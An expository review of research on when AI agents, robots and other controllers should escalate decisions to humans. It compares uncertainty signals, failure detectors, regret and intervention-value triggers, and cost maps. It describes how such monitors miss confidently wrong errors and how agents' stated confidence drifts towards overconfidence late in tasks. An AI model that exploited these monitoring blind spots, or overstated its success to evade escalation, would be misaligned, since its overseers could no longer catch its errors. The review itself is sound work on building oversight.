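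Gaus and colleagues also retrained the classifier on between 5% and 70% of the data to find the accuracy at which the uncertainty score began to rank errors consistently across training runs. That threshold was about 33% on one dataset, 58% on EGO4D and 70% on the third, so a designer can't assume that the threshold for one task applies to another. Exceeding the threshold also does not guarantee a useful trigger. The classifier with 46% accuracy was well above its 33% threshold, but when Gaus and colleagues removed half the video frames, its error rate was 56% with or without the trigger.

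Where only one model is available, the controller can ask it the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models, 50 per question. Agreement correlated with correctness in every comparison, but weakly (rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59). On graduate-level science questions with four options, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those the answer was wrong. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement less often and was then wrong 36% of the time, although the two models were about equally accurate overall. Newer models answer far more such questions correctly than these 2025 models, but a model can still become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

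Disagreement has another weakness in robots, where it can occur even when the policy is competent. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that *generative* policies, which sample each movement from a range of plausible ones, can produce very different actions from one moment to the next. For example, a competent policy may sample approaches to a cup from both the left and the right, although the gripper may collide with something if the policy switches halfway.

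### Distance from past cases and trained failure detectors

A controller is more likely to fail in situations unlike those it learned from. To measure unfamiliarity, the designer stores the model's internal representations of past inputs, each a long list of numbers, and computes how far a new input's representation is from them. The simplest measure is straight-line distance. *Mahalanobis distance* also accounts for how much the past data vary in each direction, so a deviation counts for more where the data vary little. Both measures can flag a strange input even when the output probabilities look normal, but they cannot detect mistakes in familiar situations, and they raise false alarms over harmless changes such as new wallpaper.

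If the designer has records of failures, a separate classifier can learn what precedes them. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares such a classifier with distance scores on robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The distance scores measure how much closer a step lies to past failures than to past successes. The classifier, VLA-TuG, is a small network that reads the policy's internal representations in sequence and outputs a failure score. The researchers trained it only on the part of each failed attempt before things went wrong, because later images show a failure that has already happened.

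The table gives results from simulated tasks. The score summarises how many failures a method flagged by the time they began, across false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect detector would score 100, and an alarm that went off at random at the start of attempts would score about 20.

| Signal | Familiar tasks | New skill | Time per step (graphics processor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.2 | 15.9 | 0.41 ms |
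| Straight-line distance | 68.5 | 19.0 | 13.19 ms |
| Consistency of planned movements (STAC) | 24.6 | 21.5 | 21.30 ms |
| Earlier trained classifier (SAFE-LSTM) | 62.5 | 30.1 | 0.07 ms |
| VLA-TuG | 67.8 | 39.0 | 0.12 ms |

Distance was the best signal on familiar tasks but worse than random on a skill missing from the training data, probably because a new skill lies far from both past failures and past successes, so comparing the two distances helps little. Computing distance can also take a lot of memory and time. The straight-line method needed about 3 gigabytes of memory and, on an ordinary processor, took 369 of the 400 milliseconds that the robot had for each step.

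The trained detectors handled new skills better but still missed many failures. On a real robot given an unseen task, VLA-TuG scored 25.8 and the earlier classifier 25.1. Both scores were not far above random, and the trial had only eight tasks. The labels are another source of error, since a Gemini model judged from the videos when each failure began. Podolinsky and colleagues also trained their detector to name the likely type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a bad placement. That could help with the cost estimate, because a robot about to drop a knife needs a different response from one that has merely stopped making progress.

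For software agents, a separate classifier usually reads the proposed command, as in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. This may require a full run of a second language model. A small probe on the agent's internal state needs far less compute, but only a developer with access to that state can use one. Research on language models suggests that these states contain signs of error that don't appear in the output. However, Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions can also detect wrong actions in a long task that uses tools.

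### Physical margins and properties of the action

A car can compute how close it is to a collision without using any model's confidence. *Time to collision* is the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A cyclist 30 metres ahead, with the gap closing at 10 metres per second, is three seconds away. A power-grid controller can similarly compute *line loading*, the power flowing through a line as a share of its limit. A line rated at 1,000 megawatts and carrying 900 is at 90%. The controller can also check the margin that would remain after a likely failure. If a neighbouring line failed and pushed another 200 megawatts onto this one, its loading would rise to 110%.

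These signals catch danger even when the controller is confident, and an engineer can explain each alarm. But they depend on the underlying measurements. Time to collision cannot be computed for a cyclist the perception system has not detected, and the simple formula assumes steady speeds, so it gives no warning of a child about to step out from behind a van. Margins can also be small in normal operation. Cars in dense traffic routinely pass within a metre of each other, so a trigger set to that distance would escalate constantly.

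Software agents' actions differ in how far their effects reach and whether anyone can reverse them. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person, which may be impossible to undo. A controller usually looks up reversibility in a list that people wrote in advance, and it often measures reach by counting. For example, an agent can query the database for the number of matching records before deleting them. If a command should remove three rows but matches three million, the count reveals the error before any data is lost.

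Because these properties don't depend on the model's confidence, they catch high-stakes actions that every confidence score would let through. They aren't evidence that an action is wrong, so a trigger based only on them would interrupt every routine software release. They can also miss harm that isn't visible in the command itself. Running a script called "cleanup" looks harmless unless someone reads the script, and Lin and colleagues note that identical tool calls can have different results when the environment has changed.

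### Trouble in the run and confidence in words

Some signals emerge only as a task proceeds. An agent may retry the same failing command, return to a page it has already visited, or repeatedly run into the same permission block. Counting such events takes very little computation. Yan and colleagues used this kind of signal when they improved their forecasts of coding errors by taking recent errors into account. In research that Lin and colleagues review, the pattern of uncertainty over time gave early warning that a navigating robot would oscillate, stall or wander off course. But a count takes time to build up, so it can't protect against a harmful first action.

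The controller can also ask the model how confident it is. This works with any language model, including one whose interface hides the probabilities. The answers tend to be high, round numbers. In Ding's comparison on 50 science questions, stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.21 with correctness, against 0.31 for agreement among sampled answers. However, the model gave a usable confidence figure for only 39 questions, and there were too few questions to show that either signal was better.

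Lin and colleagues had agents report, at each step of a task, their confidence in the current action and their estimate of the chance that the whole task would succeed. They compared these reports with a forecast based on the number of steps taken so far. In the table, 0.5 means that a signal separated successful runs from failing ones no better than chance, and 1 means that it separated them perfectly.

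| Agent and task | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions needing several documents | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, simulated household tasks | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, simulated household tasks | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

On the household tasks, the step count ranked runs better than the agent's stated confidence did, because failing runs continued towards the 50-step limit while successful ones finished early. The Llama agent tended to report higher chances of success in runs that went on to fail. On the document questions, the product of step confidences ranked the runs better than the step count did. The stated chance of success also did better, but by a smaller margin that could be random variation. When Lin and colleagues gave the same questions to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the step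 count was uninformative because runs averaged fewer than three steps, and stated confidence ranked the runs better. A designer therefore has to compare step count and stated confidence on the task at hand.

Stated confidence also drifted during a run. In the first ten steps of the household tasks, the Qwen agent's forecasts were about 12 percentage points too low, and in the last ten they were 42 points too high. A controller that applies a fixed threshold to this signal escalates too often at the start and too rarely at the end. The two errors partly cancel when averaged over the whole run, so a single calibration figure can hide them. All four tested setups, including the one with Gemini, became overconfident late in the run.

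Multiplying the step confidences together, as in the middle column, correctly estimates the chance that the whole run succeeds only if the steps succeed or fail independently. Lin and colleagues give the example of a two-step task in which both steps depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so the product is one-quarter. But the true chance is one-half if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. In the household tasks, the product of the Qwen agent's actual success rates over 20 steps was 49%, but 62% of runs got that far without a wrong step.

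Timing limits both signals. In runs where the agent made an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Both agents stated an average confidence of about 85% in the action that went wrong. Only 10% of those runs succeeded for Qwen and 8% for Llama. The others often failed because the agent spent its remaining steps undoing the damage. By the time the step count is high enough to signal a problem, a human may be able to do little to save the run.

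### Confidently wrong

Suppose a cyclist in dark clothing is crossing the junction, and the car's classifier gives "clear" a probability of 0.98, so the margin is wide and the entropy is low. Four other models trained on the same images make the same mistake, so the ensemble agrees. The car has detected no object, so it can't compute a time to collision. A language model describing the scene from the classifier's output will also report high confidence. Every signal looks normal because each one starts from the same faulty reading, and any threshold that would stop the car here would also stop it at junctions that really are clear.

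Gaus and colleagues produced this failure deliberately by training the classifier without a fifth of the activity types, then testing it on them. On EGO4D, it gave its top label an average probability of 0.738 for the activities left out of training and 0.663 for those it knew. An unfamiliar activity often resembles a familiar one, and the classifier assigned it to the nearest match. A robot using entropy to pick out the new activities would have done worse than chance. Entropy worked better when the missing activities were the rarest ones, which probably resembled the others less.

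More computation can make the problem worse. Farzaneh and Simeone found that when a small language model got arithmetic questions wrong, its perplexity fell the longer it reasoned. Partway through, its average perplexity was still above an illustrative threshold, so the system would have escalated to the larger model. By the end, the average had fallen below the threshold, and the system would have accepted the wrong answer.

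Detecting such errors requires information that is independent of the model's own reading. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) passed one language model's answer to a second model and measured how improbable the answer was under the second model. The second model doesn't generate any text, so the check takes a single pass. In their example, one model wrongly answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the other gives that year a low probability. On a broad multiple-choice test, this signal separated right from wrong answers with an average score of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy (on the same scale as the table of agents above). For one pair of similar-sized models from different developers, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.90.

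On some general-knowledge questions, the first model's perplexity worked better than the second opinion. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Two models can also share a mistake. Ding found that GPT models and two of the three Claude models he tested chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. This matters for any safety argument that counts two models as separate safeguards.

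A different kind of sensor is less likely to share the error. Radar does not depend on visible light, so it may register a cyclist whom the camera missed, and the car can escalate when the two disagree. Similarly, a software agent can run tests on code it has written or query a database to confirm that a record exists. Where no such check is available, the controller can use only the properties of the action itself. For example, a rule can require an agent to ask before deleting files that no one can restore, however certain the agent is that it has the right folder.

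## Why a signal of likely error can be the wrong trigger

Even if the car at the dark junction can calculate exactly how likely it is to be misreading the scene, that probability may not be enough to decide when to call the operator. The car may be misreading something that doesn't affect where it drives. Or it may be heading for a failure that the operator can't prevent, in which case the call only adds delay. The cost rule handles both situations if *C* is the real loss and *r* the real catch rate for the decision at hand. A trigger based only on a signal of likely error treats *C* and *r* as constants.

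### Errors that change nothing

A driverless car usually has a predictor, which forecasts where other road users will go, and a planner, which uses those forecasts to choose the car's path. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, describe three scenes in which the predictor is wrong. In the first, the predictor expects parked cars to turn, and the car drives on unaffected. In the second, it expects a stopped truck to pull away, and the car collides. In the third, it expects nearby cars to change lanes, and the car drives inefficiently to avoid them. A monitor that detects forecast errors would flag all three scenes, although only two went badly.

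Nakamura and colleagues instead compute the car's regret in hindsight. They take what the other road users actually did, *h*, and compare the best path the planner could have chosen with the path it took, *â*:

regret = max<sub>*a*</sub> *R*(*a*, *h*) − *R*(*â*, *h*).

The reward *R* combines road progress, lane-keeping, control effort and a penalty for collisions. The mistake about the parked cars causes no regret if the car would have chosen the same path with a correct forecast.

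Rewards are hard to compare between scenes. The collision with the truck had almost the same regret (11.4) as an aggressive swerve at an intersection (11.7). Nakamura and colleagues therefore convert rewards into probabilities, giving exponentially more probability to paths with higher reward, and subtract the probability of the path taken from that of the best path. On this scale the collision scores 0.56 and the swerve 0.34. The same formula works for planners that learn from examples and have no explicit reward. On a small wheeled robot with such a planner, a wrong forecast that brought the robot too close to a pedestrian scored 0.307, and a harmless wrong forecast scored 0.053.

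In 96 simulated driving scenes, the 20 with the highest regret and the 20 with the largest forecast errors overlapped by only 35%. One scene ranked high on forecast error mainly because the predictor repeatedly forecast that a distant vehicle would change lanes.

Nakamura and colleagues then tested whether high-regret scenes make better training data. They held out 20 scenes, retrained the predictor on some or all of the other 76, and had the car drive the held-out scenes again. The table gives results for the held-out scenes with high regret.

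| Scenes used for retraining | Collision cost | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.83 | 0.034 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.49 | 0.019 |
| 20 at random | 7.21 | 0.016 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.76 | 0.016 |
| All 76 | 1.18 | 0.013 |

Retraining on the high-regret scenes, reported as 23% of the deployment data (though 20 of 76 is 26%), cut the collision cost by 65%. The remaining cost was about half that after retraining on random scenes, but average regret was the same for both, and retraining on all the data worked much better than either. The result is tentative because only three of the held-out scenes had high regret.

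The car can't compute regret before it acts, and Nakamura and colleagues leave runtime monitors to future work. One possibility is to train a monitor with past regret as the label instead of past forecast error. Another is to run the planner on several plausible forecasts. If it chooses the same path for all of them, the car doesn't need to ask a human just because it is uncertain which forecast is correct. However, this check misses any danger that none of the forecasts includes.

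Later driving research supports the distinction. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier findings that the average distance between predicted and recorded paths does not reliably correlate with how well a system drives in simulation. Scores that measure safety more directly did better. The product of three of them, for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress, ranked driving systems in nearly the same order as the simulation did (rank correlation 0.90), though the comparison covered only eight systems. *Closing the Loop* (2025) pairs several predictors with different planners, on the grounds that driving performance depends on how the two interact.

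The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) applies the same reasoning to monitors. Missing a pedestrian can be catastrophic, while mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change the car's behaviour. The survey recommends evaluating a monitor as part of the whole system, and describes studies that run the same scenarios with and without the monitor. These studies measure how much danger the monitor removed, how much remained, and how often it interrupted the system unnecessarily.

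### Failures that asking cannot repair

In the pump controller example, a check costs $5 and a mistake costs $500. Suppose two speed changes each have a 5% chance of being wrong. For the first, the engineer can consult an independent flow meter and would catch 90% of mistakes. For the second, the engineer has only the same faulty sensor as the controller and would catch none. Asking about the first change saves $22.50 on average, for a net gain of $17.50 after paying for the check. Asking about the second wastes $5. The controller should therefore ask only about the first change, even though both are equally likely to be wrong.

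Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, study this problem in AI agents. Let *h* be the state of a task when the controller has to decide, *U<sub>a</sub>* the eventual outcome of choosing action *a*, with costs deducted, and *Q<sub>a</sub>*(*h*) its expected value. The *failure probability* is the chance of an outcome no better than zero if the agent continues:

*p*<sub>fail</sub>(*h*) = Pr(*U*<sub>continue</sub> ≤ 0 | *h*).

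In the same notation, the intervention value is

*τ*(*h*) = *Q*<sub>intervene</sub>(*h*) − *Q*<sub>continue</sub>(*h*).

Zhang and colleagues call this difference the intervention's advantage. Lin and colleagues define it the same way, and also conclude that a calibrated risk estimate is not enough to decide when to intervene. The failure probability describes only what happens if the agent carries on, not what happens if someone intervenes.

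A signal is *sufficient* for the decision if some rule based only on the signal picks a best action with probability one. When the only options are continuing and intervening, this is true exactly when the signal determines the sign of *τ*, ignoring ties. It doesn't need to determine the size of *τ*. A signal is insufficient if it takes the same value in states that require different actions.

Handing off whenever an error is likely can lower an agent's score, as in this hypothetical example. The agent has a 90% chance of failing in each of two equally common states. Success scores 1, failure scores −1, stopping the task scores 0, and a handoff to a helper subtracts 0.05.

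| State | Continue | Hand off | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper would succeed 95% of the time | −0.80 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Helper would succeed 10% of the time | −0.80 | −0.85 | 0 |

A controller that can distinguish the two states hands off in one and stops in the other, for an average of 0.425. A controller that receives only the 90% failure probability must treat them alike, so its average is at most zero. A more accurate estimate of that probability would not help, because 90% is already exact.

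Recalibrating the score with a strictly increasing formula, so that a higher old score always becomes a higher new one, would not help either. If the designer applies the same formula to the threshold, the trigger escalates exactly the same cases. Any threshold on the new score also corresponds to one on the old, so both scores allow the same set of threshold policies, and the best policy in that set is equally good. Recalibration does change which cases exceed a fixed number, so it matters to a designer who calculates a 1% threshold from costs and applies it directly. But two states with the same score before recalibration still have the same score afterward, so no threshold can escalate one without the other.

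### Replaying one moment several ways

Ordinary logs record only the outcome of the action taken, so Zhang and colleagues obtained the other outcomes by replaying tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. They recorded an agent's attempt, chose a decision point, and repeated the agent's actions up to that point, discarding any replay that departed from the original. They then ran a separate branch for each option: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, or quitting. They measured the controller's regret against the best branch.

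Success scored 1 and failure −1, minus 0.05 for a handoff and 0.01 for each step. Quitting scored 0. The agents were small language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The expert was the simulator's built-in planner, which had to finish within the same 20-step limit. The controllers were collections of decision trees that used features of the attempt so far, such as the step number, the type of action proposed and the agent's stated confidence. After training, they based each choice on these features without trying out the alternatives.

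Across 26 ALFWorld runs (each a whole experiment with its own training and test tasks), a controller triggered by predicted failure had an average regret of 0.506, compared with 0.110 for a controller that learned from the outcomes of the different branches. The failure predictor was reasonably well calibrated, with an error of 0.06. When Zhang and colleagues gave the failure-triggered controller an unfair advantage by choosing its thresholds and the order of its actions after seeing the test outcomes, its regret was still 0.275.

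These controllers differed in several ways, so Zhang and colleagues ran a matched test. They kept the features, model type and method for choosing thresholds fixed, and changed only the label the model learned to predict. They repeated the test in eight further runs with decision points spread throughout each task. In the last row of the table, the controller compares two predictions instead of applying thresholds to one.

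| What the model learned to predict | Regret, 26 runs | Regret, 8 further runs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether continuing would fail | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Outcome of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Outcome of intervening minus outcome of continuing | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Outcome of intervening | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Both outcomes separately | 0.069 | 0.095 |

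Most of the improvement came from training on the outcome the expert could achieve by intervening. Training on the difference between the outcomes with and without intervention did slightly worse, probably because that difference can be positive even when both outcomes are bad, so it can't be used to tell when to quit.

Among decision points with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. The two kinds were mixed along the whole range, so no threshold could separate them. In a related test on pooled data, recalibrating the agent's stated confidence cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret at 0.318.

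The option to quit explains much of the gap. A failed handoff scores about −1, so handing over a hopeless task instead of quitting loses about a point. If the agent couldn't quit, the same handoff would lose little more than its 0.05 fee, because the agent would have failed anyway. A failure signal is therefore a particularly poor guide for machines that can safely stop by themselves, because they have to choose among acting, asking and stopping.

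### A live test and its limits

The expert in the offline tests was close to ideal, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test on 300 new tasks. After a handoff, GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than the agents, finished the task.

| Policy | Handed off | Succeeded | Quit | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand off | 0% | 24% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | 0% | −0.391 |
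| Triggered by predicted failure | 48% | 37% | 27% | −0.146 |
| Trained on intervention outcomes | 35% | 45% | 28% | 0.020 |

The controller trained on intervention outcomes handed off less often and succeeded more often, and its average outcome was better in all six experimental runs. Its success rate was also higher than that of handing off every task, presumably because the agents solved some tasks that GPT-5.4 would have failed. But under this scoring, the best controller did only slightly better than quitting every task at the first decision, which would have scored −0.010. The test also can't show how much of the gain came from better handoffs and how much from quitting the right tasks. Since the helper was a model, the result is only indirect evidence about human reviewers.

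The advantage also depends on what the helper can do. On two reasoning benchmarks, the intervention was to have the same model work out its answer again with a tool. Training on intervention outcomes reduced regret by only 0.029 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and by 0.019 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents. The HotpotQA reduction could be due to chance.

Deciding whether to intervene is harder when the expert stops partway. When the ALFWorld expert took only two steps, a model trained to predict the outcome of intervening had a regret of 0.316, compared with 0.232 for one trained to predict failure. With three steps, the figures were 0.434 and 0.347. With six runs for each version, those differences could also be due to chance. Predicting the outcomes both with and without intervention still reduced regret, to 0.106 for two steps and 0.214 for three. The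 expert's chance of success is a good guide by itself when the expert can finish the task, but for partial help the controller also needs to know how well the agent would do without it.

The method requires an environment that researchers can replay. They can reset a simulated kitchen, but they can't return a busy street or a live power grid to an earlier moment. Human reviewers also can't judge a case afresh once they have seen it. Where replay is possible, the extra running time is manageable. Running both the continuation and the handoff took about twice as long as running the continuation alone. In a separate ALFWorld experiment with four possible actions, running a well-chosen quarter of the extra branches retained 92% of the gain.

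### Alarms that come too late

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) used replay to study simulated robot arms. They saved the state of the simulator and the robot's policy every few steps. From each saved state, they either let the robot continue or made it perform a fixed recovery manoeuvre, in which it paused, released any object it was holding and backed away before trying again. They called a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%.

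Of 66 failed attempts by one policy, 14 contained a recoverable state if the robot continued, and 34 did if it could either continue or perform a recovery manoeuvre. In the other 32, neither response met the 50% success standard at any saved moment, so even an immediate alarm would probably not have saved the attempt. The manoeuvre could probably have rescued 33 of the failures, but half of these had passed their last recoverable state by step 64 of 220. On failing attempts, a monitor triggered by a lack of movement raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

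Calling a failing state unrecoverable means only that none of the responses tried so far can recover it. *CheckVLA* (2026) defines a robot's irreversibility time as the moment after which no tested repair can restore success. A person operating the arm remotely might still succeed after that moment.

The same distinction applies to software agents. *Failure as a Process* (2026) marks three moments in a coding agent's failed attempt: the decisive error, the point after which no recovery occurs, and the first visible sign of trouble. An alarm triggered by visible trouble may come after the point of no return. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), three 100-step attempts at the same coding problem reached that point at steps 30, 62 and 91, so a fixed deadline for asking a human would be too late for some attempts and needlessly early for others.

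Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated whether it was worth restarting the robot whenever the movement monitor raised an alarm. They measured losses and savings in resets, and assumed that the time taken by a typical successful attempt was equivalent to 0.1 of a reset. The monitor caught 88% of failures and saved 87 steps each time, or about 0.09 of a reset. Each false alarm lost about 1.24 resets, because it abandoned an attempt that would have succeeded. Since only 14% of attempts failed, the monitor would have broken even with false alarms on 1% of successful attempts, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would have broken even at a rate of only about 3%.

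Across 15 pairings of a monitor with a test set, standard measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 pairings showed a lower cost than never intervening. The cost result depends on the kind of failure in the simulation, where every failed attempt ran out of time. Stopping early is much more useful when a robot might drop a glass or injure someone.

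Predicting the value of an intervention is not always useful either. *A Score Is Not a Policy* (2026) studies a model that can keep its current plan or replace it. Branching from 384 states showed that keeping the plan was better in 90% of them. A small predictor identified the better option 96% of the time, but always keeping the plan would have been right about 90% of the time.

### Missing information or a poor rule

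When a trigger chooses badly, its designer has to decide whether to train it better or to give it another signal. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, provide a way to distinguish these problems. Their controller decides whether a language model should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse, and it sees only selected features of the model's internal state. They compare four average losses:

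| Controller | Average loss in one test |
|---|---|
| Best possible with full knowledge of each case | 0.338 |
| Best possible with the selected features | 0.398 |
| Best rule of the permitted type | 0.444 |
| The rule that training produced | 0.466 |

The first increase comes from information the signal lacks, so only a different signal can remove it. The second comes from restricting the controller to simple rules, and letting the rules consider features in pairs removed most of it. The last comes from imperfect fitting, which more data or better training may reduce.

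In one example, the controller receives identical features for a request that includes arranging an accessible meeting and a request to fabricate supporting documents. Human raters gave helping a loss of 0 for the first request and 0.8 for the second. Refusing was best for the second, with a loss of 0.1. A controller that can't distinguish the requests does best to refuse both, with an average loss of 0.3125, compared with 0.05 if it could choose the best action for each.

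On 96 cases held out from training, a controller with two features lost information even though it also had access to the policy governing each request. Its information loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.1166 or 0.1082, depending on the version of the feature extractor. More features reduced the loss, sometimes to zero on the recorded cases. The requests were synthetic and the calculation covers only the responses that the raters scored, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the loss would be in a working product.

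Li and Shen also show that comparing states two at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose the controller can't distinguish three states. Asking or helping is best in the first, asking or refusing in the second, and refusing or helping in the third. Any two of these states share a best action, but no action is best in all three. They constructed this example, and a search among natural requests found no case that held up. They also prove that the smallest conflicting groups never contain more states than there are options. Checking pairs is therefore enough for a trigger that can only act or escalate, but if the controller can also stop by itself, the designer has to check groups of three.

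### When the chance of failure is enough

Failure probability is a sufficient signal if help works equally well in every case and the penalties don't vary. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a hypothetical helper always answers correctly. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −0.5, and asking the helper subtracts 0.1. Asking then always scores 0.9, while continuing scores 1 − 1.5*p* on average, so the controller should ask whenever *p* is above 1/15, or about 6.7%.

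*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) similarly assumes that the expert succeeds with the same probability *q* on every task, and concludes that calibration is the main constraint on good escalation. If failure causes a loss of *L*, escalating always leaves an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*L*, so at any given step the decision depends only on the agent's own chance of success. The paper also says that no threshold can compensate for a miscalibrated signal. This is true of confident errors, which put dangerous cases among the safe ones, but if a distortion preserves the order of cases, the designer can cancel it by moving the threshold.

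A threshold on failure probability can work even if human help isn't equally effective in every case, as long as the value of intervening changes from negative to positive only once as the failure probability rises. This is plausible for slips that a second person would easily notice, such as a misplaced decimal point in a purchase order, but less so late in a task, when a high chance of failure often means that the damage is already done.

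The overall failure rate can also settle a coarser question, whether to switch on a trigger at all, if a pilot has measured what its interventions do. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, derive a rule for this from tests of the critic model that made question-answering agents slightly worse. Let *ρ* be the share of failing tasks that intervention rescues and *δ* the share of succeeding tasks that it spoils. With a failure rate of *p*, intervention raises the success rate when *pρ* is greater than (1 − *p*)*δ*, or

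*p* > *δ*/(*ρ* + *δ*).

In a 50-task ALFWorld pilot with one agent, intervention turned about 12% of failing tasks into successes and about 56% of succeeding tasks into failures (*δ*). At those rates, intervention helps overall only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the rule predicted a gain, and success rose by 2.8 percentage points in the full test of 202 tasks. The estimate of *δ* was uncertain because only about one pilot task in ten succeeded without intervention.

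On question answering, where failures were less common, the same critic reduced another agent's success rate from 64% to 38%. The critic predicted failure well, scoring 0.94 across all the agents (0.5 would be chance). Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even if it had predicted perfectly and intervened only in attempts that would otherwise fail, success on these questions would have risen by just 4 to 8 points. They recommend a new pilot for each kind of task because they expect rates measured on one kind to be unreliable for another.

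## Building the map from signal to error cost

The cost rule compares one dollar figure with another, but signals such as entropy, line loading or a count of failed commands have units of their own. A designer therefore needs a map that converts each value of the signal into an expected error cost. Building it takes five steps:

1. List the losses an error can cause, in the same units as the cost of review.
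2. Collect past decisions with known outcomes, along with the value of the signal when the controller made each one.
3. Attach a cost to each outcome, including zero for decisions that went well.
4. Fit a table or curve that gives the average cost at each value of the signal.
5. Work out how far those averages could be from the true ones.

The map estimates what happens if the controller acts alone. The catch rate enters the rule separately, through the threshold.

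*Gather or Act?* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, 2026) carries out the first step for faults in a simulated chemical plant. The cost of a decision is the sum of a fixed charge for an emergency shutdown, penalties for lost production and for operating close to safety limits, the running cost of a backup data channel, and the effort of each repair. The calculation ends at a shutdown, so the fixed charge has to cover every later loss.

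Some losses have no market price. *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making* (2023) gives the example of a missed heart attack, whose cost depends partly on ethical and religious judgments. A designer can run the map with a low and a high estimate of such a cost, then discuss only the decisions that differ between the two.

### Where the outcomes come from

Incident logs record real losses, but they leave out unnoticed errors and decisions that went well. Twenty incidents at a high signal value mean little without a count of the decisions at that value that caused no trouble.

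Simulation can supply outcomes that no log contains, because researchers can try several actions from the same state, as Zhang and colleagues did with household tasks. Mohammadi Ruzbahani did this for 9,908 decision points in the chemical plant, each with 4 to 35 possible actions, and found a problem with the obvious way of labelling them.

Suppose the readings from a group of sensors stop changing. Either a network link has failed or an input module has frozen, and the wrong repair leaves the plant drifting towards a shutdown. Tracing the link takes two minutes and would show which fault occurred. But if the link has failed in the simulated world, the simulator will show that repairing it works, so tracing it first seems unnecessary. With these *hindsight labels*, gathering evidence was the best choice in only 1.1% to 1.3% of decisions.

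Mohammadi Ruzbahani then simulated both causes and weighted the results by each cause's probability, given what the operator had seen. Gathering evidence was now the best choice in 15.5% of the ambiguous decisions in ordinary incidents, and in 33.1% of those in a harder set with no backup channel. A human is often a source of evidence, so hindsight labels could make escalation look just as useless.

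The effect on a trained rule was smaller. Training on the weighted labels cut regret by 11% on the harder set and made no significant difference on ordinary incidents. If the weights are correct, the two kinds of label have the same average over many similar cases, so a model can learn from either. Hindsight labels are noisier, and they mislead most when used to judge a single decision.

Expert ratings are useful where errors are too rare or too dangerous to observe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* uses them for 125 actions by software agents. One author labelled each action as safe, needing approval or forbidden, and a table gave the cost of each response to each label. A map built this way predicts that author's judgment, which may differ from the real loss, especially on the 54 actions chosen because they were ambiguous.

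Using several raters can reduce this problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment, recommends asking raters for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, then correcting the pooled answers against cases with known outcomes. Correcting the pooled answers worked more reliably than correcting each rater.

Human corrections are the most plentiful source of data on error cost once a system is running. But a correction shows only that the engineer disagreed with the controller. Unless the engineer notes what would have happened without the correction, changing a harmless setting counts the same as preventing a flood. A week without corrections may mean that the controller made no mistakes or that the engineer stopped checking.

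### The pump in three bands

Suppose the waterworks has records of 10,000 speed changes that the pump controller made without review, and sorts them into three bands by signal value. A check costs $5, the engineer catches 80% of mistakes, and waiting costs nothing. The controller should then escalate when the expected error cost exceeds $5/0.8, or $6.25.

| Band | Decisions | Errors | Cost of each error | Expected error cost | Approximate 95% range |
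|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 9 | $500 | $0.50 | $0.23 to $0.95 |
| Middle | 900 | 18 | $500 | $10 | $6 to $16 |
| High | 100 | 20 | $2,000 | $400 | $250 to $580 |

The expected error cost is the total loss in a band divided by the number of decisions in it. It is above $6.25 in the middle and high bands, so the controller escalates decisions in both. If the next 10,000 decisions are similar, checking the 1,000 that fall in these bands will cost $5,000 and prevent about $39,200 of losses.

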